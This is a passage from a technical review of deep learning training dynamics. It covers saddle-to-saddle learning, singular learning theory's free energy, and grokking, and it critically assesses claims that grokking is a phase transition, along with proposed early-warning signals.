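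Experimenters who stop training early could still think there is a threshold. After 5τ, a network that started at a = 0.001 has learned 5% of a relationship with s = 0.25, 23% of one with s = 0.5 and 96% of one with s = 1. The fraction learned rises steeply but smoothly with s, and the differences disappear with longer training.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* nevertheless lists "sharp phase transitions" among the behaviours of deep linear networks. The phrase has some basis, since the rise takes up an ever smaller share of the run as the starting weights shrink. But the rise never gets faster, and the limit involves small starting weights, not a large system. "Escape from a saddle" is a better description because it explains the delay and predicts its length.

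Larger linear networks learn many relationships at once. Saxe and colleagues split the data into independent patterns, each linking a set of inputs to a set of outputs with its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights line up with these patterns, each pattern follows the growth equation separately. In simulations, networks that started from small random weights came close to the calculated curves. So did a network with nonlinear units, though the researchers warned that this probably depends on the task. They also noted that these linear networks have no inferior minima in which training could get trapped.

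### Broad categories before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applied these equations to how children learn categories. Children generally tell animals from plants before they tell birds from fish. The network had to predict an item's properties, such as whether a canary can fly.

The items in a small example modelled on theirs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All of them grow, the animals move, and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The data contain four patterns. The pattern shared by all the items has a strength of 2.65, and the difference between animals and plants has a strength of 1.73. The difference between canary and salmon has a strength of 1, as does the difference between oak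 and rose. If every pattern starts at 0.001, the network reaches half strength on the shared pattern at 1.5τ, on the difference between animals and plants at 2.2τ, and on the other two at 3.5τ. It learns broad distinctions first because more of the properties depend on them.

In the same example, the network makes a temporary error. Once it has learned that animals differ from plants, it generalizes the canary's ability to fly to both animals. Its prediction that a salmon can fly rises from almost 0 to about 0.38 at 2.6τ, then falls back towards 0 as it learns to tell the two animals apart. Children also hold false beliefs that they cannot have learned from direct experience, such as that worms have bones.

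A network with a single layer of weights shows neither the broad-to-fine order nor the false prediction that a salmon can fly. Each pattern grows as s(1 − exp(−t/τ)), so all of them reach half strength at 0.69τ, and the prediction that a salmon can fly stays at zero. Both effects therefore come from the combination of structured data and two layers of weights.

The match with children is qualitative, because the researchers did not fit the curves to individual children's progress. One finding seems to conflict with the theory: people learn names such as "bird" faster than either "animal" or "robin". Saxe and his co-authors reply that naming studies involve older children than studies of early categories. They also show that a middle level can have the strongest pattern if its categories differ enough from one another. The theory can therefore accommodate either order, so a proper test would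 need to measure the statistics of what children see and hear.

### Moving from saddle to saddle

After a network learns its strongest pattern, it can slow down again near another saddle before it learns the next one. Researchers call this *saddle-to-saddle* learning. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a general account that also covers nonlinear networks and attention. Attention is the main component of transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Each *attention head* selects which earlier parts of a text to take information from.

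Their explanation is based on the fact that a large network can imitate a smaller one, for example if some of its units have zero weights. The small network's best solution is then also a point in the large network where the loss has zero gradient, usually a saddle. Units with identical weights also receive identical updates, so they keep acting as one. A network can therefore behave like a smaller one for a long time. When it leaves a saddle, it gains one or a few more effective units and can represent something more complex.

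Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why a network may add only one unit at a time. In linear networks, the cause is the data, because the network learns strong patterns faster than weak ones. In a simplified form of attention, the cause is the starting weights. The simplest equation for the attention case is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of a head's weights. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the smaller one has only reached 0.038 when the larger one reaches 1, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to about 26.

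These mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding units to linear networks barely affected the plateaus, but adding heads to simplified attention models shortened them, because the starting sizes lie closer together when there are more heads. When all the patterns in the data had the same strength, the linear network had only its initial plateau, while the attention model still learned in steps.

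The plateaus in both models gradually shortened as the initial weights increased. The same design can therefore learn in more or less distinct stages, or smoothly, depending on its initial weights. Zhang and colleagues also expect some common networks not to show the full sequence. Two-layer networks with tanh units, for instance, start out almost linear but are not then guided towards the next saddle.

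Rawal and DeWeese (2026) developed a more exact theory of the first plateau's length in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. They studied networks in which the first r layers start with small weights of size ε. If r = 1, shrinking ε does not lengthen the plateau. If r = 2, the plateau grows with log(1/ε), as in the two-weight network. If r is 3 or more, it grows as 1/ε^(r−2), so with four small layers a tenfold reduction in ε makes the plateau 100 times longer. The plateau halves when the linear correlation between inputs and targets doubles. Rawal and DeWeese calibrated the formula on one condition and then used it to predict the plateau's length in others, including networks trained on images of handwritten digits and small photographs.

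They also found that networks with a single output leave the first saddle once, even if the task contains several features, and that all the features begin to grow together. Researchers therefore cannot count the abilities a network has gained by counting the drops in its loss.

### Stages in small transformers

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in a sequence from 12 earlier ones. The earlier symbols formed three groups of four that differed in importance. At first all three attention heads focused on the most important group. One head then moved to the second most important group, and later another moved to the least important. When the researchers gave the heads identical initial weights, the network learned only the first pattern, because nothing could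 make the heads diverge.

When all the groups were equally important, the network learned one pattern and then the other two together, so the number of stages depended on differences in the data. The number also fell as the training set got smaller. With 600 sequences, the network relied mostly on the first two groups and gave little weight to the third. Yüksel and colleagues proved that a simplified version of their model learns in steps, but their results for full transformers are experimental.

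*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a transformer with one layer of attention, in a setting where one symbol is common and the others are rare. The network first learns how frequent the symbols are, while its attention hardly changes. Near the next saddle, attention grows exponentially and concentrates on the common symbol. The network's representations of the symbols then shift, which weakens that focus. The same cycle appeared in transformers trained on Wikipedia articles and short stories.

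This model also contains a bifurcation. If the rare symbols are all equally frequent, training gets stuck at a point where the loss has no slope. A slight difference between their frequencies changes the set of such points and lets training continue. This difference is the control parameter, which researchers set in the data and keep constant during a run. The bifurcation explains why training can reach the next stage, but the timing depends on the saddle.

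Other work identifies the intermediate solutions. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied transformers that should predict the next symbol from several preceding ones. They showed that solutions using fewer symbols are nearly flat points in the loss landscape, at least for very long sequences and very large weights. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a small network learning modular addition gains one new wave-like component at each saddle.

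Researchers have not proved that large networks train this way. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves results about the first escape in a common type of deep network but only suggests that further saddles follow. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls a proof covering all of training, especially in deeper networks, an open problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the link between saddles and specialised attention heads is not fully established in realistic transformers. It also notes that performance can change suddenly without a sudden change in any single component. The same is true of the two-weight network, where both weights change smoothly.

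### What the local learning coefficient measures

Singular learning theory explains the preference for simple solutions by how much room they occupy among all possible settings of the parameters. Take a solution that is a minimum of the loss, at least locally, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks approximately as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

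apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If ε halves, the volume around a solution with λ = 5 falls by a factor of 32. Around a solution with λ = 20, it falls by a factor of about a million. A low λ means that the network can vary in many ways without getting much worse.

A direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds ½ to λ, and a completely flat direction adds nothing. In the two-weight network, every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = s is a perfect solution. These pairs form a curve, so the loss is flat along it and rises only across it. This gives λ = ½, whereas two fully determined parameters would give λ = 1.

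This volume accounts for the second term in the free energy. A Bayesian learner gives every setting of the parameters a probability based on how well it fits the data. With n examples, differences in average loss much smaller than 1/n hardly matter, so a solution effectively has a volume of about n^(−λ) around it. Its fit contributes a factor of exp(−nL). Multiplying the two gives the solution's relative probability, and the negative logarithm of that product is

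F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where log is the natural logarithm.

### A transition driven by the amount of data

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.20 and λ = 5, and a complex one has L = 0.19 and λ = 20. The complex solution fits better, but a smaller volume of parameters around it fits nearly as well.

| Examples, n | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 234.5 | 328.2 | Overwhelmingly for simple |
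| 14,000 | 2,847.7 | 2,850.9 | About 25 to 1 for simple |
| 14,360 | 2,919.9 | 2,919.8 | About even |
| 15,000 | 3,048.1 | 3,042.3 | About 320 to 1 for complex |

The two solutions stay where they are in the landscape, but the learner's preference switches as the control parameter n passes about 14,360.

The switch meets the stricter definition of a phase transition because it sharpens as the system grows. In this example, the odds shift from 20 to 1 in favor of the simple solution to 20 to 1 in favor of the complex one over about 670 extra examples, or about 5% of n. If a larger network raised the difference in λ from 15 to 150, the switch would come near n = 181,650 and would still take about 650 examples, or less than 0.4% of n.

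The Bayesian model differs in one respect from the Amsterdam group's cusp model of children's reasoning, which predicts hysteresis. An ideal Bayesian learner always adopts the solution with the lowest free energy, so if experimenters removed examples, it would return to the simple solution at the same number of examples where it had switched to the complex one. A real network might show hysteresis, since gradient descent could leave it in the complex solution after the simple one had come to have lower free energy.

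Experiments with real networks support the general trade-off. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as data compression, where a complex rule is preferred only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the extra length needed to describe the rule. They predicted that networks would move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grew. On a partly artificial benchmark, the networks moved through the features in the same order as ideal compressors. This makes the amount of data a plausible control parameter for trained networks too, but it does not establish that they switch at the n given by the free energy formula.

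### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The Bayesian calculation concerns data sets of different sizes n, but a training run often reuses one data set. The number of steps then rises while n stays the same, so the theory predicts no transition during the run. Yet deep linear networks still learn in stages under these conditions. The correspondence between n and training time is more natural for a language model that sees new text at each step, because the two then increase together. Even so, gradient descent has to find a path to the better solution.

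Supporters of singular learning theory connect the two by treating Bayesian learning as an idealised model of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers replace the optimiser with a Bayesian learner, use singular learning theory to predict stages, and then test the predictions on networks trained in the usual way. Some of the tests use estimates of λ at successive checkpoints.

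The most favourable case is a small network that must compress six inputs into two dimensions. Its solutions arrange the inputs as polygons, and researchers could list these solutions and calculate λ for some of them. They used the theory to predict that a Bayesian learner would switch from a pentagon to a hexagon near n = 600, and numerical sampling confirmed this. When they trained the network by gradient descent, it paused at solutions from the same list. Its loss fell and its estimated λ rose as it moved from one solution to another.

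This is good evidence for the theory of Bayesian learning, and it shows that both processes can visit the same solutions, but not that they switch between them for the same reason. Saddle-to-saddle learning also goes from simple, high-loss solutions to complex, low-loss ones, so the order alone cannot separate the two explanations. The prediction of n = 600 needed a constant that the short formula leaves out. Without that constant, the predicted switch would be near n = 445.

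Lee and colleagues tested a less obvious prediction about how one training example influences the network's loss on another. If a Bayesian learner assigns probabilities p and 1 − p to two solutions, part of this influence is proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9, so influence may peak in the middle of a transition. It may also change sign.

They found both effects in the linear network that learns categories. Extra training on dogs helped it learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered this once it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining the network without one of the items gave a similar pattern. Briefly removing an item had the largest effect when its estimated influence peaked. The influence of an example therefore depends on when the network sees it, much as the effect of experience can depend on a child's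 age.

But the success of this prediction does not favour the Bayesian explanation, because Lee and colleagues also derived the changing influence directly from the linear network's equations, in which gradient descent near saddles is enough to produce it.

The two theories also differ on what can count as a stage. The free energy formula applies to a region around a solution that has the lowest loss in that region. The plateau in the two-weight network lies near a saddle, which has points of lower loss right beside it, so the formula does not apply there without modification. Nobody has proved that the sudden changes in ordinary training correspond to exchanges of free energy. To compare the explanations, researchers could vary the initial weights and the amount of data separately. Smaller initial weights should lengthen a plateau near a saddle, but the free energy formula does not depend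 on them.

### Learning mechanics, and what an attractor can be

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes to develop results of this kind into a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how a network's parameters change during training. It compares deep linear networks to the hydrogen atom, a simple case that physicists can solve and use to understand harder ones. The theory would start from the learning rule and make quantitative predictions, with explicit limits on where it applies. The programme also draws on simplifying limits, empirical laws, the study of training settings, and behaviour that recurs across networks.

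Knowing the equation that governs training is not enough, because so many parts interact. Researchers in the programme accept that each solvable nonlinear model covers only part of the problem and that no single framework yet unites the models.

In these models, whether learning happens in stages depends on the set-up. Researchers can reach one simplifying limit, the "lazy" regime, by scaling up a network's output. Each weight then changes very little, and the network learns almost like a model with a single layer of adjustable weights, without the slow start near a saddle. In the "rich" regime, the network's internal features change substantially, and if its initial weights are very small, it often learns one component after another.

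The programme also compares trained networks to physical systems that settle into equilibrium at the bottom of a valley, which suggests a meaning for "attractor". When gradient descent takes very small steps on a fixed landscape, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖²,

if we measure time in suitable units. The right-hand side is never positive, so the loss cannot rise and training cannot repeat a cycle. A horse's trot is a repeating cycle, so training of this kind has no counterpart to a gait. Its attractors can only be minima. Large steps and random samples of data complicate this picture, and training can then oscillate.

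A network disturbed from a minimum may not return to the same weights. Suppose the two-weight network has learned s = 1 with both weights equal to 1, and someone changes w₁ to 1.5. Further training brings the product w₁w₂ back to 1, but the weights settle at about 1.34 and 0.74. The attractor is the whole curve of solutions where w₁w₂ = 1, and the network recovers its behaviour by returning to any point on that curve.

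A plateau near a saddle is not an attractor in this sense. If the two-weight network with s = 1 starts at a = 0.001 and a is then doubled, the network never returns to its earlier course and reaches half strength 0.35τ sooner. In a metastable state, a small disturbance would die away. Researchers can tell the two apart by copying a checkpoint from the plateau, disturbing each copy slightly and continuing to train. Near a saddle, the disturbances should change when the copies begin to improve. In a metastable state, the copies should first return to the same behaviour, and only a larger disturbance should make them leave that state.

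## Controlled experiments on grokking

Researchers can't solve the training equations of most networks that grok, but they can train thousands of these small networks, changing one setting at a time. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that networks with smaller training sets needed more training before they generalised. Researchers have since studied what changes inside the network during this delay, and whether the rise in accuracy is a phase transition.

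### The circuit for modular addition

Most of these experiments use modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a prime p. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 50 leaves 37. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer does this. The model places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation.

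For a given frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two numbers with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Each possible answer c then gets a score proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct remainder. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. At k = 30 the same wrong answer scores −0.10. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies, which makes the correct answer stand out. Waves of this kind are called Fourier components.

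Nanda and colleagues followed two solutions through training by deleting parts of the network at successive checkpoints. Without the important Fourier components, a checkpoint could rely only on memorised answers. With only those components, it had to use the general method. They found three phases:

1. **Memorisation.** The network fits the training pairs and does badly on the others.
2. **Circuit formation.** The Fourier circuit grows gradually while test accuracy stays low.
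3. **Cleanup.** The memorising components shrink, and test accuracy rises.

According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), test accuracy became perfect only during cleanup, after the network had learned the general method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from what the network has memorised, which adds noise to the output of the general circuit.

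This account identifies the circuit that training produces but does not explain why training produces it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to represent addition with waves does not mean that gradient descent must learn to do so. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation for two-layer networks, based on a "lottery ticket" mechanism in which the frequencies with the most favourable random starting values come to dominate.

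### What hidden progress means for "sudden"

The growth of the circuit before accuracy improves is the best-known example of *hidden progress*. A simplified calculation shows how gradual changes can produce a jump. Suppose that on every test pair, the Fourier circuit gives the right answer a lead that grows by 0.1 every thousand steps. The memorising components favour some wrong answer by between 1.8 and 2.2, depending on the pair, and this advantage shrinks at the same rate. The first test pair becomes correct at step 9,000 and the last at step 11,000. Accuracy therefore stays at 0 for 9,000 steps and then rises to 100% in the next 2,000, although the circuit and the memorising components change at a constant rate throughout.

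Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking is a gradual amplification of structure, not a sudden shift. This is convincing for the course of a single run, but it doesn't rule out a phase transition, because any system takes time to move to a new state, and its parts may change smoothly on the way. To test for a phase transition, experimenters need to vary a quantity such as the amount of data and see whether the final state of training changes abruptly.

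Hidden progress is also easier to find after training than during it. Nanda and colleagues had to work out the finished circuit and identify its frequencies before they could calculate their measures. Someone watching a new network train would not yet know which frequencies to measure.

### Rival explanations of the delay

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, summarises two influential explanations of grokking. The first, from Varma and colleagues, is that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete under weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each training step. The generalising circuit can produce equally confident answers with smaller parameters, so weight decay gradually favours it. The memorising circuit also needs larger parameters as the training set grows, while the generalising circuit needs about the same.

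Kumar and colleagues instead explain grokking as a move from the lazy to the rich regime. The network first fits the training data while its internal features hardly change, and only later develops features suited to the task. The two explanations are compatible, since the new features may belong to the more efficient circuit.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains the delay by the overall size of the parameters. Training loss plotted against this size is typically L-shaped, while test loss is U-shaped. A network with large parameters can therefore fit the training data perfectly but fail on the test data until weight decay shrinks the parameters to the size where test loss is lowest. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules. They also used it to eliminate grokking on arithmetic-like tasks, so grokking is not an unavoidable stage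 in learning those tasks.

Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions to data. Linear regression has no internal features to change, so a move to the rich regime, in which a network's features change, cannot explain every case of grokking.

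If weight decay acts alone, the delay can occur without a barrier or critical point. Each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of weight decay (not the local learning coefficient here). With η = 0.001, the parameters halve in about 690 steps at λ = 1 and in about 6,900 steps at λ = 0.1. But a limit on training time can make this smooth relation between λ and the delay look like a threshold. If grokking required the parameters to halve and training stopped after 20,000 steps, networks would grok only with λ above about 0.035.

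In Verma's 210 runs of transformers trained with p = 97 at different strengths of weight decay (λ), the chance of grokking rose steeply around λ = 0.0158. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, the average time to grok fell from 1,090 to 83 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. This 13-fold reduction for a 20-fold increase in weight decay is close to what simple shrinkage of the weights would give. Experimenters can clearly use weight decay to control grokking, but the runs had a fixed length, so the threshold may only separate networks that grok in time from those that would have grokked later. The threshold also varied with the network's design and was about 0.051 in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network without attention.

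### Finite-size scaling

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* describes the most careful test for a phase transition. It uses *finite-size scaling*, a method physicists developed because no real or simulated system is infinitely large. Physicists compare systems of several sizes and check whether the change sharpens as the systems get larger, as a true transition should.

The researchers used the prime p as the size of the system because it determines how many numbers the network must handle. Their control parameter was the training fraction f, the share of all p² pairs that the network trains on. They kept the transformer's design and training settings fixed. The main experiment used 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 random starting points for each combination. A second experiment used six primes up to 397 and 11 closely spaced fractions.

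Their order parameter describes the network's internal activity on pairs outside the training set. This activity varies along 128 independent directions. They divided the variance along the five strongest directions by the variance along all the others, and took the logarithm:

m = log(variance in the top five / variance in the rest).

The measure m is 0 when the top five patterns account for half of the variance and about 2.2 when they account for 90%. It rises as activity concentrates on a few patterns, as happens when a Fourier circuit dominates. It does not use test accuracy or assume that the patterns are waves.

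The researchers first plotted the final value of m against the training fraction. The rise became steeper as p grew, as it should if a sharp boundary exists in the limit of large p. But smooth changes can also become steeper over a limited range of sizes.

They next looked at how much the 50 networks in each group differed, using a version of the *Binder cumulant*,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets mean an average over the networks. U is 2/3 if every network ends with the same nonzero value. It is 1/3 if half of them end at 0 and half at 1, and −2.3 if only one in ten ends at 1. Away from a transition, this pattern of differences changes with the size of the system. At the transition it should look the same at every size, so the curves of U for different sizes should cross at one value of the control parameter.

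The curves crossed near a training fraction of 0.390 in the first experiment and 0.418 in the second. The crossings for different pairs of sizes were closer together in the second experiment, with a spread of 0.019 instead of 0.057. A shared crossing is stronger evidence of a transition than steepness alone, because a crossover would not be expected to produce one. The two estimates differ by 0.028, which is more than the spread in the second experiment, so that spread understates the uncertainty about the boundary.

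The third test examined the variance of m across networks, which should peak at the transition. The height of the peak should level off as p grows in a crossover, but keep growing in a true transition. The researchers fitted both patterns and compared them using AIC, a score that balances closeness of fit against the number of adjustable parameters. Continued growth had the better score by 11.4 in the first experiment and 16.8 in the second. On the usual interpretation, a difference of 16.8 means that the better model is about 4,400 times as likely as the other.

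That figure applies to only one smooth alternative, a curve that levels off exponentially, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test every possible crossover. The sizes they tested cover less than a tenfold range, so the peak could still level off at larger primes.

The experiments could not determine the type of transition. In a *first-order* transition, such as melting, two states can coexist and the system jumps between them. In a *continuous* transition, the new order grows from zero without a jump. The lowest value of U was close to zero in the first experiment, which suggested a continuous transition. In the second, it became clearly negative at the two largest primes, which is typical of a first-order transition. But if two states coexisted, networks near the boundary should have formed two clusters. They did not, so bimodality, one of the catastrophe flags, was absent.

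The negative values may partly come from the measure. U changes if every value of m shifts by the same amount, and m is zero where the top five directions hold half of the variance, a point with no special physical meaning. Using the top three directions led to the same overall conclusion, but using the top ten weakened it.

It is also debatable whether p measures only the task's size. At a training fraction of 0.4, the network trains on about 1,100 pairs when p = 53 and about 63,000 when p = 397. Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, trained MLPs with different values of p and found that the delay was longest at p = 41 and disappeared at p = 67 and above. Their networks and training settings were different, so this does not refute the transformer results, but it shows that raising p can change how a network learns the task as well as the task's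 size.

Another problem is that training lasted at most 40,000 steps. Networks with smaller training sets take longer to grok, so some networks below the boundary might have generalised later. Longer runs would show whether the boundary moves. But the time limit does not obviously explain why curves for different sizes cross at nearly the same point, so the result remains the best available evidence for a phase transition in grokking.

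It supports a transition between runs with different training fractions. The researchers averaged m over the end of each run, so they did not check whether test accuracy jumps at a critical moment during training. A network trained on 60% of the pairs is past the boundary from its first step, but it may still memorise first and generalise later.

### Networks trapped in a metastable state

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, explain the delay as a wait in a metastable state. They studied deep linear networks with a penalty on large weights. In the two-weight network, a penalty of strength β changes the outcome only gradually. The network ends at a = s − β, or at zero if β exceeds s. With a third layer, the loss for one feature becomes

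L(a) = ½(s − a)² + (3β/2) a^(2/3),

where s is the strength of the feature in the data and a is how much of it the network has learned.

Near a = 0, the second term rises faster than the first term falls, so ignoring the feature is always a local minimum. With s = 0.8 and β = 0.2, for example, the loss is 0.320 at a = 0, rises to 0.326 at a = 0.017, and then falls to 0.233 at a = 0.56. A network at a = 0 would have a lower loss if it used the feature, but its loss would first have to rise slightly. If β rises above 3(s/4)^(4/3), or about 0.35 in this example, the second minimum merges with the maximum and disappears. This is a true bifurcation, and experimenters can set its control parameter, β.

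Ersoy and Wiesner trained networks with 170 parameters on data with two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. As they changed β, the error jumped near β = 0.36 and 0.42, close to the formula's values of 0.35 and 0.41. They then set β to 0.32 and compared different starting points, using 50 random seeds. Networks that started from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. Networks first trained at a slightly higher β, where they could keep only one feature, stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the second. Networks that started without either feature took more than 10,000 epochs.

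The final setting was the same in every case, so the difference came from the network's history. The cusp model predicts this kind of dependence on the past for children's reasoning. However, the researchers plotted only one sweep of β, so they did not compare the switching points for rising and falling β.

They attribute the escapes to the sampling noise in gradient descent. In physics, the average time a system needs to escape over a barrier often follows the *Arrhenius law*,

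τ = τ₀ exp(ΔE/T),

where ΔE is the height of the barrier and T the temperature. In a network, the step size η divided by the number of examples per step, B, plays the part of temperature. The logarithm of the escape time should therefore rise in a straight line with B/η. With five step sizes between 0.0005 and 0.005, a straight line explained 99.1% of the variation in the logarithm.

This fit is less decisive than it looks, because networks also learn more slowly with smaller steps. If the escape time were proportional to 1/η, with no barrier, a straight line through the same five points would still explain about 91% of the variation. The Arrhenius law does fit better, but all five step sizes were at most one-sixteenth of the one in the main trapping experiment.

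The height of the barrier is a bigger problem. The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated for the easiest path. They attribute the gap to the many other directions in which the weights can vary. But in their formula, this correction multiplies every escape time by the same factor, which moves the line up or down without making it steeper. Their loss formula also implies that the two states have equal loss at 84% of the critical β, or about 0.30. At 0.32 the trapped state should have slightly lower loss, so the formula does not explain why the networks left it permanently.

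Most importantly, Ersoy and Wiesner trapped these networks on purpose, whereas ordinary grokking begins from random weights. In the main experiment, training and test error fell together, so the network did not fit the training data while still failing on the test data. A further experiment with only 25 training examples did produce such a gap, which closed after about 1,500 epochs. But the stated batch size was 64, larger than the training set. Unless the researchers drew examples repeatedly, every step used all the data, and there was no sampling noise to push the network over a barrier. With β at 0.0025, the barrier would also have been tiny, so the delay may have been a slow escape from near a saddle point.

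### First-order transition, glass or slow drift

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel had already described grokking as a first-order transition in 2024, using a theory of two-layer networks in a limit where fluctuations average out. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, the 2024 account involves an entropy barrier. The loss need not rise between the two states, but so few parameter settings connect them that a network takes a long time to move from one to the other.

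Zhang and colleagues looked for this barrier and did not find it. They compared grokking to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too quickly to crystallise. Its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement and then relax very slowly. This process doesn't require a critical point at which one state replaces another. Memorisation corresponds to the rapid cooling and generalisation to the slow relaxation.

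*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* argues that its shared crossings fit a phase transition better than a general slowdown, but both could be occurring. The training fraction may determine whether a network eventually settles on the generalising solution, while slow relaxation determines how long a particular network takes to reach it.

Hidden progress is evidence against a simple barrier. If a network could escape only by a chance push, it would be no closer to escaping after 5,000 epochs than after 50, but in modular addition the Fourier circuit grows throughout the delay. One could test this by copying a checkpoint halfway through the delay and training each copy with a different random order of examples. If escape depends on chance, the time left before grokking should vary widely between copies, with a standard deviation about as large as the average. If the networks are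 moving steadily towards the general solution, the copies should grok at nearly the same time.

Acharya and Dhakal give further evidence against noise as the main cause. Their MLPs grokked even though each step used the full training set, which eliminates the sampling noise that Ersoy and Wiesner rely on. When they added random noise of equal strength in all directions to ordinary gradient descent, the networks did not grok. They propose that the generalising solution lies in a valley that is too narrow for the optimiser to settle in at first. On a curve with curvature h, each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so if h is above 2/η, the network overshoots further every time. Their optimiser, AdamW, reduces its effective step size when gradients have been large, which could eventually let the network settle in the valley. Sampling noise is therefore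 not necessary for grokking, though networks may still cross barriers in some other way.

### Early-warning signals

If grokking is a transition, some internal quantity might announce it. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, proposed the spectral entropy of a network's internal activity,

H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log d,

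where pⱼ is the share of the variance along direction j and d is the number of directions. H is 1 if the variance is spread evenly and 0 if a single direction holds all of it. In transformers trained on addition with p = 97, H fell from about 0.78 to 0.609 by the time the network grokked. With 128 directions, this is like going from an even spread over 44 directions to an even spread over 19.

Truong and colleagues report that H dropped before grokking in all 10 of their main runs, on average 1,020 steps ahead. Grokking took 14,360 steps on average, so the warning came in the last 7% of that period. The warning sign was a fall in H of more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps. The threshold of 0.609 is the average value of H at the moment of grokking, so it cannot give much warning by itself.

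They also fitted a formula that predicts the remaining time from how far H is above the threshold:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65.

They report an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first forecast within 20% of the true time. But an observer can't know that a forecast is accurate until the network has grokked. At the starting value of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, so the earliest forecasts mostly repeat the average delay. A forecast for a single run has a margin of error of about 6,000 steps either way.

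Truong and colleagues connect this pattern with critical slowing down, but the formula implies that the change speeds up as grokking approaches. H takes about 7,800 steps to fall from 0.78 to 0.709 and only about 1,750 to fall the last 0.05. Kelso and colleagues detected critical slowing down in finger movements by disturbing the movements and timing their recovery, a test that Truong and colleagues did not run on the networks.

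The signal was less reliable on other tasks and designs. On a task about combining rearrangements of five objects, it came before grokking in only 5 of 10 runs. The researchers attribute the misses to the short delays on this task. The signal was also a false alarm in an MLP, whose entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 but which had not generalised after 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues suggest that MLPs lack the built-in tendency to form Fourier features. However, all 10 of Verma's MLPs grokked at a weight decay of 0.07, so the training settings may have caused the failure.

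They also tested whether the fall in entropy matters by mixing a tenth of another example's internal activity into that of each example during training. This kept the entropy higher and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. The delay was about 8,300 steps when they also kept the size of the parameters on its usual course, so a change in parameter size does not explain it. But the researchers acknowledge that mixing examples might make the task harder to learn in other ways.

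Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, proposes a warning signal based on gradients. The method places all the parameters on an arbitrary graph. Parameters with the largest gradients pass part of them to their neighbours, which may then do the same, like a small avalanche. Wang measured how the size of the largest avalanche grows with the number of parameters N:

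largest avalanche ∝ N^D.

Unrelated random gradients give D = 1. In transformers trained on modular addition, D fell from about 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 afterwards. In small networks learning the logical function XOR, D rose from 0.90 to 1.20, as Wang (2026) reports in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*. XOR has only four examples, which were used for both training and testing, so the XOR networks did not show delayed generalisation.

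Wang reports that D separated networks that would grok from those that would not 100 to 200 epochs in advance. However, D can't be calculated for a single run, because it requires networks of several sizes. Wang saw D cross 1 only after aligning the runs by when each one grokked. The earliest grokked at epoch 29, so a lead of 100 epochs can't apply to every run. The networks that failed to grok also included sizes absent from the successful group, which could explain some of the separation.

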